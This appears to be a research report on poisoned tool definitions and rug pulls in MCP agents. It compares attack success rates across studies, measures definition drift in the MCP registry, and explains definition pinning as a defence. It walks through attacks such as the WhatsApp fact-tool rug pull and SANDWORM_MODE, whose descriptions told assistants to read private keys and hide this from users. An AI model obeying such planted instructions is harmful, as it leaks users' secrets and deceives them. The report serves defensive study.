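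Their design can't really support that conclusion. Most of the other clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Cursor used its default mix of models, so its failures could come from the client or the models. The researchers credit the model's refusals for stopping the file-reading attack in three clients. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the same models through every framework and found that the model mattered far more than the framework. However, they tested code libraries, so a well-designed approval screen in a finished product could make a difference that their tests would not detect.

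### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The attack success rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 70.9% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 61.8% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 2.62% for poisoned descriptions in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Differences this large for the same model must come mainly from the tests.

Part of the explanation is the rule for success. *MCPXKIT* (2025), which presents a toolkit for analysing MCP security, adds a further variant.

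| Source | What had to happen for the attack to succeed |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the malicious action |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | The agent sent a call that served the attack, or a request reached the attacker's web server |
| Zhang and colleagues | The workspace showed that the attacker had achieved the goal |
| *MCPXKIT* | The agent used the malicious tool or produced results in line with its purpose |

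Wang and colleagues counted the calls a model intended to make, without running them. This tends to raise their success rates, because some of those calls might have failed in practice, if a file was missing, for example. But they also counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failed attack, because it is not stealthy, and this tends to lower their rates. *MCPXKIT* counts such a call as a success. About half of Shaikh and Montaruli's successes were calls to tools on the malicious server, and many of these might have counted as failures in Wang and colleagues' earlier benchmark.

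The scenarios also differ. Shaikh and Montaruli looked mainly for the theft of one planted secret, while the other teams included actions such as changing data or stopping a process. The teams also tested different generations of models, with a few overlaps such as DeepSeek-R1. The fall from an average of 36.5% in 2025 to 22.9% in 2026 therefore isn't evidence that models in general improved by that amount.

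DeepSeek-R1's low rate in 2026 may also be due to failures to call tools. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model completed its tasks without an attack, so a model that rarely managed to call any tool would look as resistant in their results as one that noticed every attack.

### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable. They argue that the attack exploits the same skill at following instructions and using tools that makes a model useful. If they are right, the problem should get worse as models improve.

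The strongest support comes from Qwen3, which has an optional reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem in writing before it answers. Turning this mode on raised the attack success rate at all four model sizes that Wang and colleagues tested. In the version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the rate rose from 23.7% to 58.5%. Size had a less regular effect. With reasoning on, the 14-billion version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion version was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

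Zhang and colleagues compare attack success with the share of users' tasks that each model completed while under attack. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest attack success rate (60.94%) and the highest task completion rate (86.37%). GPT-5 also completed most of the tasks (84.33%), but its attack success rate was below average, at 37.17%.

Weak models can also score well because carrying out an attack takes several correct tool calls, and a model that can't make them will fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest attack success rate in the same tests, 19.74%, but it completed only about a third of the users' tasks.

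In the 2026 results, vulnerability fell in Anthropic's newer models but rose in Mistral's Large series. Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 all had rates below 2%, compared with the older Haiku 4.5 (12.5%) and Sonnet 4.5 (14.5%). Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Large 2 to 43.7% for Large 3, which was also more vulnerable than the much smaller Ministral 3 14B. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a far lower rate than its general model, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found for the company's earlier pair.

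Shaikh and Montaruli think the main factor is how much each provider invests in alignment, which here means training a model to refuse instructions it should not follow. They inferred this from the pattern and had no data on that investment, but the inference is reasonable because training can teach a model to refuse an attack it is capable of carrying out. The 2025 correlation may have held because few providers had yet trained their models against this kind of attack. Shaikh and Montaruli still warn that better instruction-following could make future models more susceptible, and Mistral's figures suggest that this is a real concern for providers who don't train against these attacks.

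### Known attacks with fixed wording

The low rates for the newest models may understate their vulnerability. Shaikh and Montaruli drew their scenarios from published techniques and acknowledge that some models' training data may have included similar attacks. A model that has learned to recognise a request to send a private file to an unknown address might still follow one phrased in an unfamiliar way. Testing this would require attacks that appeared after the model's training ended.

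The wording was also the same for every model, whereas a real attacker can try many versions and publish the one that works. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that automatically optimised descriptions succeeded more often than Wang and colleagues' hand-written ones across 12 model settings. An average over 45 scenarios, several of which hardly ever succeed, is a poor guide to what such an attacker could achieve. The success rate in the best scenario for a given model would be more informative, but most people quote the average.

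Shaikh and Montaruli sent the agent only one user request per test. In normal use, a poisoned description stays in the context through many requests, so there are more chances that one of them will suit the attack. But a long conversation also adds other text that could distract the model from the description. Single-request tests cannot show which effect is larger.

### Definitions that change during use

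None of the success rates above is for a rug pull, in which an approved tool definition becomes malicious while the agent is using it. Shaikh and Montaruli include rug pulls in their catalogue of attacks, but the frameworks they tested fetch the tool list at most once per session, and each test used a single request, so the client had no occasion to fetch a changed definition. Wang and colleagues put the poisoned tool in place from the start, and Zhang and colleagues' 12 types of attack do not include a rug pull.

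The rates for ordinary poisoning are probably a fair estimate for descriptions that change between sessions. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) describes a rug pull in which the altered description arrives when the user downloads the server again. A model that starts a fresh session normally has no record of the earlier text, so the altered description is the same to it as one that was poisoned all along.

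The effect of changing a tool's description mid-conversation is harder to predict, because the context still holds earlier calls to the tool and their results. That history might make the model more likely to follow the new description, or it might make a sudden new instruction look out of place. Li and Gao found that old context can affect tool choice. When they removed a server and resumed an earlier conversation, models sometimes picked one of the server's missing tools from the history, and none of the four applications checked whether the tool still existed before trying to call it.

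*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) comes closer to testing changes during use, with attacks on the tools that web pages offer to agents at runtime. One attack, which exploited a race between tool registrations, got all three models to call the malicious tool every time. Injecting text into a description worked in 59% of cases on average. Both figures count calls to the malicious tool, so they don't measure how a model responds when a description changes after the user has approved it.

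## Why do tool definitions change after approval, and how often?

Most changes to a tool's definition come from ordinary software maintenance. A developer adds a feature, rewords a confusing description or removes an unused tool, and the next agent to connect receives the new text. An attacker can deliver poisoned text in the same way. *Definition drift* is any change to a definition after the user approved it, harmless or hostile. A *rug pull* is a hostile change to a tool or its definition after approval.

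Tool definitions change a lot over a server's lifetime, but nobody appears to have published what share of live servers change theirs in a typical month. The largest studies of change cover entries in a public catalogue of servers, and those entries don't contain tool definitions.

### How a new definition reaches the agent

Many servers are installed as packages on the user's machine, so the simplest way for a tool definition to change is through a package update. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an argument for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. The server's name stayed the same, and a user could miss the change because a configuration that doesn't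 fix a version may use the new release automatically.

The operator of a remote server can change a tool definition by editing the program on their own machine, without releasing anything. The next `tools/list` reply then contains the new definition. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, describes a hypothetical wallpaper tool whose provider adds code that uploads the user's financial documents. The provider keeps the label "v1.0" so that clients don't prompt the user to approve it again.

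Remote servers can change without the user installing anything, and in August 2026 they made up about half of the MCP registry, the official public catalogue where developers publish servers. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) found that on 14 July, 42.6% of the registry's servers were available only over the internet and 50.4% only as packages. By 22 August, the figures were 49.7% and 43.6%. Afsar warns that two counts can't establish a trend.

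Some servers generate their tool definitions at run time. A database server, for instance, might build its tool descriptions from the names of its tables, so the text would change when somebody adds a table. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) excluded servers that generate definitions at run time when selecting 100 servers to study, but the selection doesn't show how common they are.

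A server's web address, or endpoint, can also move to a different host, which may run different software. The person in control can change too, when a new maintainer takes over the project or somebody steals the publisher's account. Either of them can then use any of the other routes.

| Route | Server's name | Version number |
|---|---|---|
| Package update | Stays the same | Changes |
| Remote server edited in place | Stays the same | Can stay the same |
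| Definition generated at run time | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Endpoint moved to another host | Stays the same | Changes if the publisher records the move as a new version |
| New maintainer | Can stay the same | Depends on how the maintainer makes the change |
| Stolen account | Stays the same | Depends on how the thief makes the change |

The registry makes it harder for a stranger to claim an abandoned name by tying each namespace to a GitHub account or a verified internet domain. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reports that 71.8% of names depend on a GitHub account and the rest on a domain. This does not protect a name from a thief who controls the account.

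Bharti also looked for names that disappeared from the registry and came back, since a returning name might have a new owner. There were 778 such returns over 89 days. The entry had changed in only 43 of them, including 12 with a different description. The data doesn't include ownership, so it can't show whether any of the names had a new owner.

### The fact-of-the-day tool that redirected WhatsApp messages

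When Invariant Labs first warned of rug pulls in April 2025, it compared them with malicious packages on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, where a publisher can add harmful code after people have started to trust a package. A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a rug pull on an agent with two servers. A trusted one let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The attacker's server offered a tool called `get_fact_of_the_day`. The attack ran as follows:

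1. The user installed the attacker's server. The tool's description was a single sentence about getting a random fact, and the user approved it.
2. When the server started for the second time, it sent a new description for the same tool. This contained an instruction to address every WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and to add the user's recent chats to the text.
3. The user asked the agent to send a message. The model called the trusted WhatsApp tool, but with the attacker's number and the chats included.
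4. Cursor, which was running the agent, asked the user to confirm the call. The dialog showed a phone number and what looked like the one-word message "Hi". A long run of spaces had pushed the stolen chats out of view to the right.

The poisoned description presented the unfamiliar number as a proxy that would forward messages to the real recipient. This was another case of shadowing, so the agent never had to call the fact tool. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help because the message went out from the user's own account like any other. The attack could steal only chats the agent had already listed in the same conversation, and Invariant Labs did not report a success rate.

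The server program contained both the harmless description and the poisoned one, and it switched to the poisoned one on its second launch, so its name, version number and package file could all stay the same. A user who had locked the server to one version, or checked that its package file was unchanged, would still have received the poisoned text, and only comparing the descriptions themselves would have revealed the switch.

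Invariant Labs points out that an attacker could also activate the second description briefly or for selected users. A researcher who installed the same server to investigate might then see only the sentence about random facts.

### Why approval tied to a name does not notice

The obvious way for a host to remember a user's approvals is by tool name. In the WhatsApp case, the host would record that the user allows `get_fact_of_the_day` from that server. At the second launch, the server sends a tool with the same name but a completely different description. The host would find the earlier approval and not ask again, because the record doesn't include the description.

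Adding the version number to the record would catch an honest package update but not the wallpaper tool, because the server's operator chooses both the version number and the description. Bhatt and colleagues note that clients typically don't fetch and check the full definition again each time the agent uses an approved tool.

Ameur and colleagues looked at how eight MCP clients and security scanners handle a tool whose input schema changes to accept more than before. They found none that asks the user to approve the tool again, although they couldn't determine the behaviour of two. VS Code, for example, keeps an approval as long as the tool's identifier stays the same. The Vercel AI SDK, a developer library, can flag any change, but only if the developer turns the check on. The survey is small, and the researchers ran only four of the eight products themselves.

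### How often registry entries change

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole MCP registry in August 2026. It listed 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared each version of these servers with the previous one, checking the description, packages and web addresses. At least one of these had changed for 4,547 servers, or 51.1% of the 8,900.

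For 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Any edit to a description counts, even a corrected typo, and about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had edited their description.

The change most relevant to security is a move to another host, which 370 servers (4.2%) made while keeping their name. Kraishan calls this the closest thing to a rug pull that can be seen in the registry. The risk to existing users depends on their client, because a client that saved the old address and never looks the server up again wouldn't follow the move.

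Bharti, who runs a commercial scanner of registry descriptions, instead followed the registry over time, using 120 snapshots from between 30 April and 28 July 2026. For each server in each snapshot, Bharti computed a digest of the whole entry and another of the description alone. A digest is a short value calculated from data, and it changes when the data changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions had changed.

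The most active 5% of servers made 61% of the changes, and 75.2% of servers never changed. Extrapolating from the daily rate therefore overstates how many servers change in a month. On a typical day, about 1.47% of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share with at least one change after 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or 35.8%. The measured share was a third of that because the same servers kept changing.

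New servers also changed more often than old ones. Among the servers Bharti could follow throughout, there were 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week and 6.9 in the tenth. Among the servers in Kraishan's data that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, so at least half changed on the day they appeared. Some of this is probably developers correcting a listing they have just published, but it also means a review at installation can soon be out of date.

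A server's description is more likely to change if it has changed before. Among servers listed since the start of Bharti's study, 13.8% of those that rewrote their description in the first half of the period did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. But only about 5% had rewritten their description before, so rechecking the 5% with the most rewrites caught only about 20% of the servers already in the registry whose descriptions later changed. It also couldn't cover servers that joined later.

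### Why one study found half and another a quarter

The 51.1% in Kraishan's study and the 75.2% of servers that never changed in Bharti's are percentages of different totals, so they don't necessarily conflict.

| | Kraishan | Bharti |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to August 2026 | 30 April to 28 July 2026 |
| Servers compared | 8,900 with more than one version | 18,748 that appeared in enough snapshots |
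| What counted as a change | Description, packages or web addresses | Any part of the entry |
| Servers that changed | 4,547 | 4,652 |
| Share of the servers compared | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Share of all 21,643 servers | 21.0% | Not applicable |

Kraishan left out the 12,743 servers with a single version because there was nothing to compare. If they count as unchanged, the share of servers that changed falls to 21.0%, close to Bharti's 24.8%. The agreement is partly coincidence, since Kraishan covered a longer period but fewer kinds of change. Still, both results are consistent with between a fifth and a quarter of servers in the registry having changed their entry.

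The servers people actually use may change more often than that. Afsar tried to start 400 packages picked at random from the registry. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with a client, 37.5% failed to start properly, and most of the rest needed credentials. If many of the failures are abandoned projects, they would add to the number of servers that never change but would be a poor guide to the servers in a user's own configuration.

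### Changes in the tool definitions themselves

A registry entry contains a server's name, a description of the server as a whole (at most 100 characters), and the package or web address where clients can get the server. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records, because the entry format has no place for them. The fact-of-the-day server could have switched to its poisoned tool description without any change to its entry.

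Kraishan argues that the registry figures therefore understate how unstable servers are. They do understate how often servers change in any way, but they could either understate or overstate how often tool definitions change, because a developer can also reword a server's entry or move the server to a new host without changing any of its tools.

To measure changes in definitions, researchers have to run the servers and request their tools. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCPEvol-Bench* for 9,273 versions of 515 servers from npm, the main public catalogue of JavaScript packages. Of the tools in a server's first version, 32.5% had changed by its latest version and 22.1% had disappeared. A user who approved every tool at the start and kept updating would therefore have seen more than half of them change or disappear. These figures cover each server's whole history, an average of 18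 versions, so they can't be converted into a monthly rate. The sample includes only servers that still worked when the researchers deployed them.

Ameur and colleagues studied fewer servers but compared each release with the next. They installed 604 releases of 39 packages from January 2025 to September 2026 and sent each a `tools/list` request. Across 565 pairs of successive releases, they found 2,004 cases in which an existing tool had a new description or input schema. In 807 of these, only the description changed. The newer releases also added 907 tools.

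The rate depended heavily on who maintained the server. The official reference servers averaged roughly one changed tool for every three updates, while popular servers from other developers averaged about eight changed tools per update. A single decision can account for many changes, as when one mobile-automation server added the same two arguments to 37 tools. Ameur and colleagues state that their sample can't give a rate for all servers.

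Both studies reconstruct old tool definitions from packages that anyone can still download. Nobody can do this for a remote server, because its old definitions disappear when the operator replaces them. Liu and colleagues did check 1,869 remote servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. The most common changes to their tools included reworded argument descriptions and new optional arguments, but they don't report how many of the remote servers changed their definitions.

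*Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a test for rug pulls on internet-facing servers. Its scanner requests the tool list, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, and requests the list again. It reports a rug pull if a tool's name or input schema has changed without an announcement from the server. The test would miss an attack like the WhatsApp one, which changed only the description, and not until the next launch. Thirty seconds is also far too short to show how often definitions change in normal use.

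*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 59 tools repeatedly over eleven weeks and found that 7 changed while their version numbers stayed the same, but it compared the tools' responses rather than their definitions. A study could measure how often definitions change by collecting them in full from the same remote servers every day for several months. This would need only ordinary `tools/list` requests, plus credentials for the servers that require them.

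### Maintenance and takeover look alike

Servers seem mostly to grow, as one would expect from developers adding features. Liu and colleagues found that the average number of tools, the number of arguments and the length of descriptions all rose from version to version. Among servers that state their number of tools in their registry description, Bharti counted 248 increases in that number and 17 decreases.

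A well-intentioned change can still matter to the user who approved the old definition. Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 of the schema changes in their sample added or widened an argument that determines what a tool acts on, where data goes or how an action runs. One of these changes added `webhookUrl`, an argument that takes a web address, to Firecrawl's server. A developer might add such an argument so that users can send data to their own systems, but an attacker could use an identical definition to send the data somewhere else.

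Even an improvement can change what an existing request does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of GitHub's official server. When a request to create a repository doesn't specify whether it should be private, version 1.3.0 creates a public one and version 1.4.0 a private one. The newer default is safer, but if a model relies on it while using a server that still runs the old version, it would publish code that the user expected to stay private.

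The registry data gives even less information about why entries change. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves to a new host are routine, but notes that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Someone who steals a publisher's account can publish a new version with the owner's credentials. Bharti's digests show that an entry changed, but not who changed it or why.

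Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness in their code. The weaknesses were mostly careless settings, such as accepting connections without a password, so they are weak evidence of foul play. Kraishan attributes the link to disorganised projects, which both change their entries often and make more security mistakes. The same scan found no openly poisoned tool descriptions.

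An attacker's change to a definition is therefore hard to notice among the many harmless edits. If a client had alerted its users to each of the 2,004 changes that Ameur and colleagues found, nearly all of the alerts would probably have been about new features and reworded sentences.

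## Has tool poisoning been found in real use?

Attackers have used poisoned tool descriptions in at least one piece of malware, released publicly in February 2026. It is unclear whether any agent followed the instructions on a real user's machine. Most of the other evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations or from attacks on MCP users that worked differently.

A demonstration shows that an attack works on a system the researchers control. A disclosed vulnerability is a flaw in a released product that somebody could have exploited, even if nobody did. In an attack on real users, somebody uses harmful software or a flaw against the public. Any of these counts as tool poisoning only if the hostile instructions are in a tool definition.

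| Case | Kind of evidence | Where the hostile part was |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs' addition, email and WhatsApp tests, 2025 | Demonstration | Tool descriptions |
| Cursor's approval flaw, 2025 | Disclosed vulnerability | The command that starts a server |
| Context7 documentation flaw, 2026 | Disclosed vulnerability | Text in a tool's results |
| `postmark-mcp`, 2025 | Attack on real users | The server's code |
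| SANDWORM_MODE, 2026 | Attack on real users | Tool descriptions, alongside ordinary malicious code |
| Mittwald breach, 2026 | Attack on real users | A flaw in an honest server |
| Microsoft's finance example, 2026 | Scenario, with a general claim about real cases | A tool description |

### Malware that installed its own poisoned server

The security company Socket first described the malware SANDWORM_MODE, and Raj analysed its code for another security company, Endor Labs, in *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026). The malware spread through npm in packages whose names resembled popular ones, such as `suport-color` for `supports-color`. In *Denying the Worm* (2026), CrowdStrike counted 19 packages published under two aliases.

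A developer who installed one of these by mistake ran the attacker's code, which immediately began collecting access tokens and other secrets. On developers' machines, it then waited two to four days before unpacking its remaining parts. One of these targeted the developer's AI assistant:

1. The malware wrote a small MCP server to a hidden folder.
2. It searched for the settings files of assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, and added the new server to each one it found.
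3. The server offered three tools with ordinary names, including `lint_check` and `index_project`, according to SC Media.
4. Each tool's description included an instruction to read the user's private keys and cloud credentials, pass them in an argument called `context`, and not tell the user.
5. If the assistant complied, the server saved the credentials in a file on the same machine.

The method closely resembles Invariant Labs' addition tool. CrowdStrike says the instructions were in the server's "system prompt", but Raj and SC Media both say they were in the tool descriptions, which makes this a clear case of tool poisoning. It was not a rug pull, because the descriptions were malicious from the start and the malware itself added the server.

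Raj found no code that sent the saved file to the attacker, and suggests that the feature was unfinished or that a later program would collect the file. The rest of the malware sent out stolen secrets by other routes, so a victim could lose data even if the assistant ignored the instructions. CrowdStrike's review, published five months later, names no victim and calls the campaign a proof of concept for an emerging class of attack.

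Malware that can already run code on a machine can still benefit from asking an assistant to read files. The server stays in the assistant's settings from one session to the next, and its activity is probably harder to notice because coding assistants open files and run commands all day. CrowdStrike investigated 14 of the malware's behaviours and found that only 9 could produce any signal for its monitoring software, and only 2 were distinctive enough to trigger alerts that customers would see. The lack of reported victims is therefore weak evidence that the poisoned descriptions never worked.

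### The email package that copied every message

Postmark, an email service, maintains an official MCP server that lets AI assistants send emails. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company published a copy of its code on npm under the name `postmark-mcp`. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September according to The Hacker News (2025), added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

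Koi reports that nothing else changed in that version, so the attack was in the code and not in the tool's description. The model received no malicious instruction and called the tool with the recipient the user wanted. The server then added another recipient, which did not appear in the model's context. This was a rug pull but not tool poisoning, and comparing the old and new definitions would not have revealed it.

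Nobody knows how many people the attack reached. Koi estimated that it reached 300 organisations, assuming that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation. Koi also assumed 10 to 50 emails a day per organisation, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. Only the download count was measured, and it can include several downloads by the same user. Koi, which sells protection against malicious packages, describes its figures as guesswork.

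The package may also have had less time to earn trust than Koi's account implies. Koi portrays it as an established part of developers' daily work, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates its first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. The developer deleted the package before the end of the month, after Koi contacted him, so the malicious version was on npm for less than two weeks. Copies people had already installed could still send emails to him after the deletion.

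Other malicious packages also carry the attack in their code. The security company Xygeni describes a group of MCP packages on npm that search the user's machine for cryptocurrency wallets and keys whenever an agent calls any of their tools. Eight of the packages contained identical copies of the search program. The agent's call only starts the program, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade the model to do anything unusual.

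A more recent incident, at the German web host Mittwald, was a theft of credentials through a flaw in a legitimate server and should not be counted as tool poisoning. Mittwald offered an MCP server through which customers' AI assistants could manage their accounts. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker exploited the flaw to read customers' session tokens, which give access to an account without a password. The attacker compromised 56 customer projects. Mittwald believes that the attacker used AI tools, but the only evidence it has offered is the timing of entries in its logs.

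### An approval in Cursor that covered only a name

CVE-2025-54136 identifies a flaw in how Cursor remembered approvals. A Cursor project can include a file that lists MCP servers, with a name for each server, a command that starts it, and any arguments for that command. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry, but Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that it tied the approval to the name alone. Anyone who could edit the file could replace an approved entry's command or arguments, and Cursor would run the new version without asking again.

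The researchers, from the security company Check Point, built a working attack. They added an entry with a harmless command to a shared project, got it approved, and then replaced the command with one that gave them remote access to the victim's computer. The new command ran every time the victim opened the project. An attacker would need permission to edit the shared project or a way to write files on the victim's machine, according to *CVE-2025-54136*, an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute. This limits the likely attackers to collaborators and people who have already broken into the project or the victim's machine.

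Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. They found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a new approval prompt, so approval effectively applied to the entry's full contents rather than its name.

The advisory's title refers to the modification of "MCP Server Definitions" (GCVE, 2025), which are easy to confuse with tool definitions. The flaw concerned the command that starts the server. This command runs on the user's machine whether or not a model is involved. A check on the file's entry would not detect a server that keeps the same command but sends a new tool description, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

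The security company Tenable says nobody exploited the flaw before its developers knew about it. Attackers could have exploited it later against people who hadn't updated, but this is a disclosed vulnerability rather than a known attack.

A flaw in Context7, a popular MCP server that supplies coding assistants with documentation, was closer to tool poisoning because exploiting it depended on getting the model to follow planted instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that anyone with a GitHub account could register a software library on the service and attach instructions for AI assistants, which Context7 passed on unfiltered. In a test by the security team Noma Labs, an assistant that requested documentation for such a library searched for files containing secrets, sent their contents to the researchers' repository and deleted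 local files.

Context7's operator released a fix five days after the researchers reported the flaw in February 2026, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack. The hostile text arrived in the tool's results, so the tool definition could be harmless.

### Did Microsoft observe the attack it describes?

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a detailed account of a poisoned tool description in a company's finance team. The team's agent can look up approved suppliers, use email and call an outside service to check invoice details. The service's owner on the team has approved it, but nobody has done a separate security review.

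A developer then updates the outside service. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but its description now includes an instruction, presented as a fraud check, for the agent to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and include a summary of them in its next request. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary with the request. The service returns a plausible answer and forwards the invoice data to the attacker.

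This would be a clear example of a rug pull, but the account reads as a hypothetical scenario. Microsoft calls it an "attack pattern", gives no date or losses, and says some of the steps depend on how the targeted company has configured its software. The post is also partly a guide to Microsoft's own security products, which it matches to each stage of the attack.

Microsoft does go further in one sentence, saying that the pattern reflects techniques "observed in 2026" against a growing range of business agents. It adds in a note at the end that it is not disclosing details of any specific affected organisation. Microsoft may have seen real attacks that it can't discuss, but "observed" could also cover tests by researchers. The post is good evidence that Microsoft takes the threat seriously, but it doesn't describe any cases or say how many there were, so it is weak evidence that the attack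 has happened.

### A search that found no poisoned descriptions

The largest search for poisoned tool descriptions found none. Kraishan scanned the public source code of 14,353 servers from the MCP registry and calculated a 95% upper bound of 0.027%, or about four of the servers scanned, for the share containing overt poisoning. When a scan of n servers detects no poisoning, the formula for this bound reduces to 3.84 / (n + 3.84). The bound allows for chance but not for poisoned text that the scanner failed to recognise.

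The scanner used four text patterns, which matched instructions to ignore earlier instructions, hide actions from the user or read credential files before acting, as well as emphatic tags like those in published attacks. An attacker could avoid all four with different wording, and Kraishan acknowledges that disguised instructions could escape the scanner. Patterns of this kind would probably also miss Kosman's attack through an argument's name, because it contained no explicit instruction.

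The bound also depends on how many tool definitions the scanner could find. It extracted 69,027 tools from 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it downloaded, and applied the poisoning patterns only to those tools. If only those repositories count, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 0.09%, which is still low but more than three times the published figure.

Kraishan checked the scanner's accuracy by hand on 42 flagged examples of each of the other seven types of weakness, but there were no flagged examples of tool poisoning to check. Kraishan also reviewed 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found two problems, neither of which was poisoning. This is mildly reassuring, but 120 files are too few to conclude much about such a rare attack. A better test would have been to plant known poisoned descriptions in the code and count how many the scanner caught.

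Public source code can also differ from what users run. The operator of a remote server can send a description that never appears in the public repository, and an npm package can contain code that isn't on its GitHub page. Kraishan did not run any of the servers, so the study could not check for these differences. About a third of the registry's servers had no code available to scan. A search in August 2026 also could not find hostile text removed earlier.

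VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, used AI-based code analysis to flag 1,408 MCP-related repositories as potentially problematic. The categories included risky update scripts and code that reads credential files, as well as servers that impersonate others. Many of the flagged repositories could be the result of careless programming, and VirusTotal was still reviewing the results by hand. The figure doesn't show how many servers were malicious, let alone how many had poisoned descriptions.

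Kraishan's result is also compatible with the SANDWORM_MODE attack. That malware created its poisoned server on the victim's machine and added it to the assistant's settings, so the server didn't need an entry in the registry.

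## How does pinning a definition on first use work?

Pinning checks whether a tool definition has changed since the user approved it, not whether the definition is malicious. A program can easily detect a change by comparing the two texts, but an attacker's edit can look like a developer's.

### The idea comes from SSH

*Trust on first use* means accepting something at first contact without outside proof, recording it, and objecting if it later differs. The best-known example is SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers. When a user first connects to a server, the SSH client has no record of the server's public key, so it shows a short digest of the key and asks whether to continue. If the user agrees, the client saves the key in a file of known hosts. On later connections, it compares the server's key with the saved one. If they differ, it displays a warning and normally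 refuses to connect.

Pinning a key on first use assumes that nobody interfered with the first connection. If an attacker intercepted that connection, the client saved the attacker's key and will treat the attacker as genuine from then on. Users can rule this out by checking the key's digest with the server's administrator, but those who accept the key without checking are protected only from attackers who arrive later.

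First contact with a tool definition usually happens when the user installs the server, and pinning depends on the definition having been harmless when the user approved it. The user can do more to check this than with an SSH key, because a definition is readable text. But developers often rewrite tool definitions, while SSH keys rarely change, so a mismatch is much weaker evidence of an attack than it is with SSH.

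Pinning an SSH key also differs from pinning a tool definition in what it proves about identity. An SSH server has to prove that it holds the private key, so copying its public key doesn't help an impostor. But anyone can copy a tool definition and serve it from another machine. Trail of Bits' overview page *Model Context Protocol* defines trust-on-first-use pinning in the SSH sense, as recording a server's certificate or fingerprint to recognise the server later. The company's own pinning tool records the text of the definitions instead, which gives a different guarantee.

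### The algorithm

A client that pins tool definitions works as follows:

1. It sends a `tools/list` request and receives a definition for each tool.
2. It rewrites each definition in a *canonical form*, a single fixed way of writing the same data, so that differences in layout disappear.
3. It computes a digest of each canonical form with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256.
4. It shows the definitions to the user and stores the digest of each one the user approves, filed under the server's identity and the tool's name. This stored digest is the pin.
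5. On every later fetch, it repeats steps 1 to 3 and compares the new digests with the pins.
6. It passes on only the definitions that match, and withholds everything else from the model.

The comparison in step 5 puts each tool in one of four classes.

| Class | Is there a pin? | Is the tool in the new list? | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Yes | Yes, with an equal digest | The definition |
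| Changed | Yes | Yes, with a different digest | Nothing until the user approves the new version |
| Added | No | Yes | Nothing until the user approves the tool |
| Removed | Yes | No | Nothing, because there is no definition to pass on |

Added tools need as much attention as changed ones, because shadowing works through a new tool's description without changing the definition the user approved for the trusted tool.

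The client has to carry out step 6 before the text enters the model's context. Checking a definition only when the agent calls the tool would be too late, because a description can influence the model without any call. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) makes this argument for placing the check between the server's descriptions and the context window.

A digest is enough to detect a change but can't show what changed. A client that displays the old and new text side by side must therefore also keep a copy of the approved definition.

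### What a match proves

Nobody has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so equal digests mean, for practical purposes, that the two canonical forms are identical. The hashed fields then have the same content as when the user approved them, apart from any differences that the canonical form removes.

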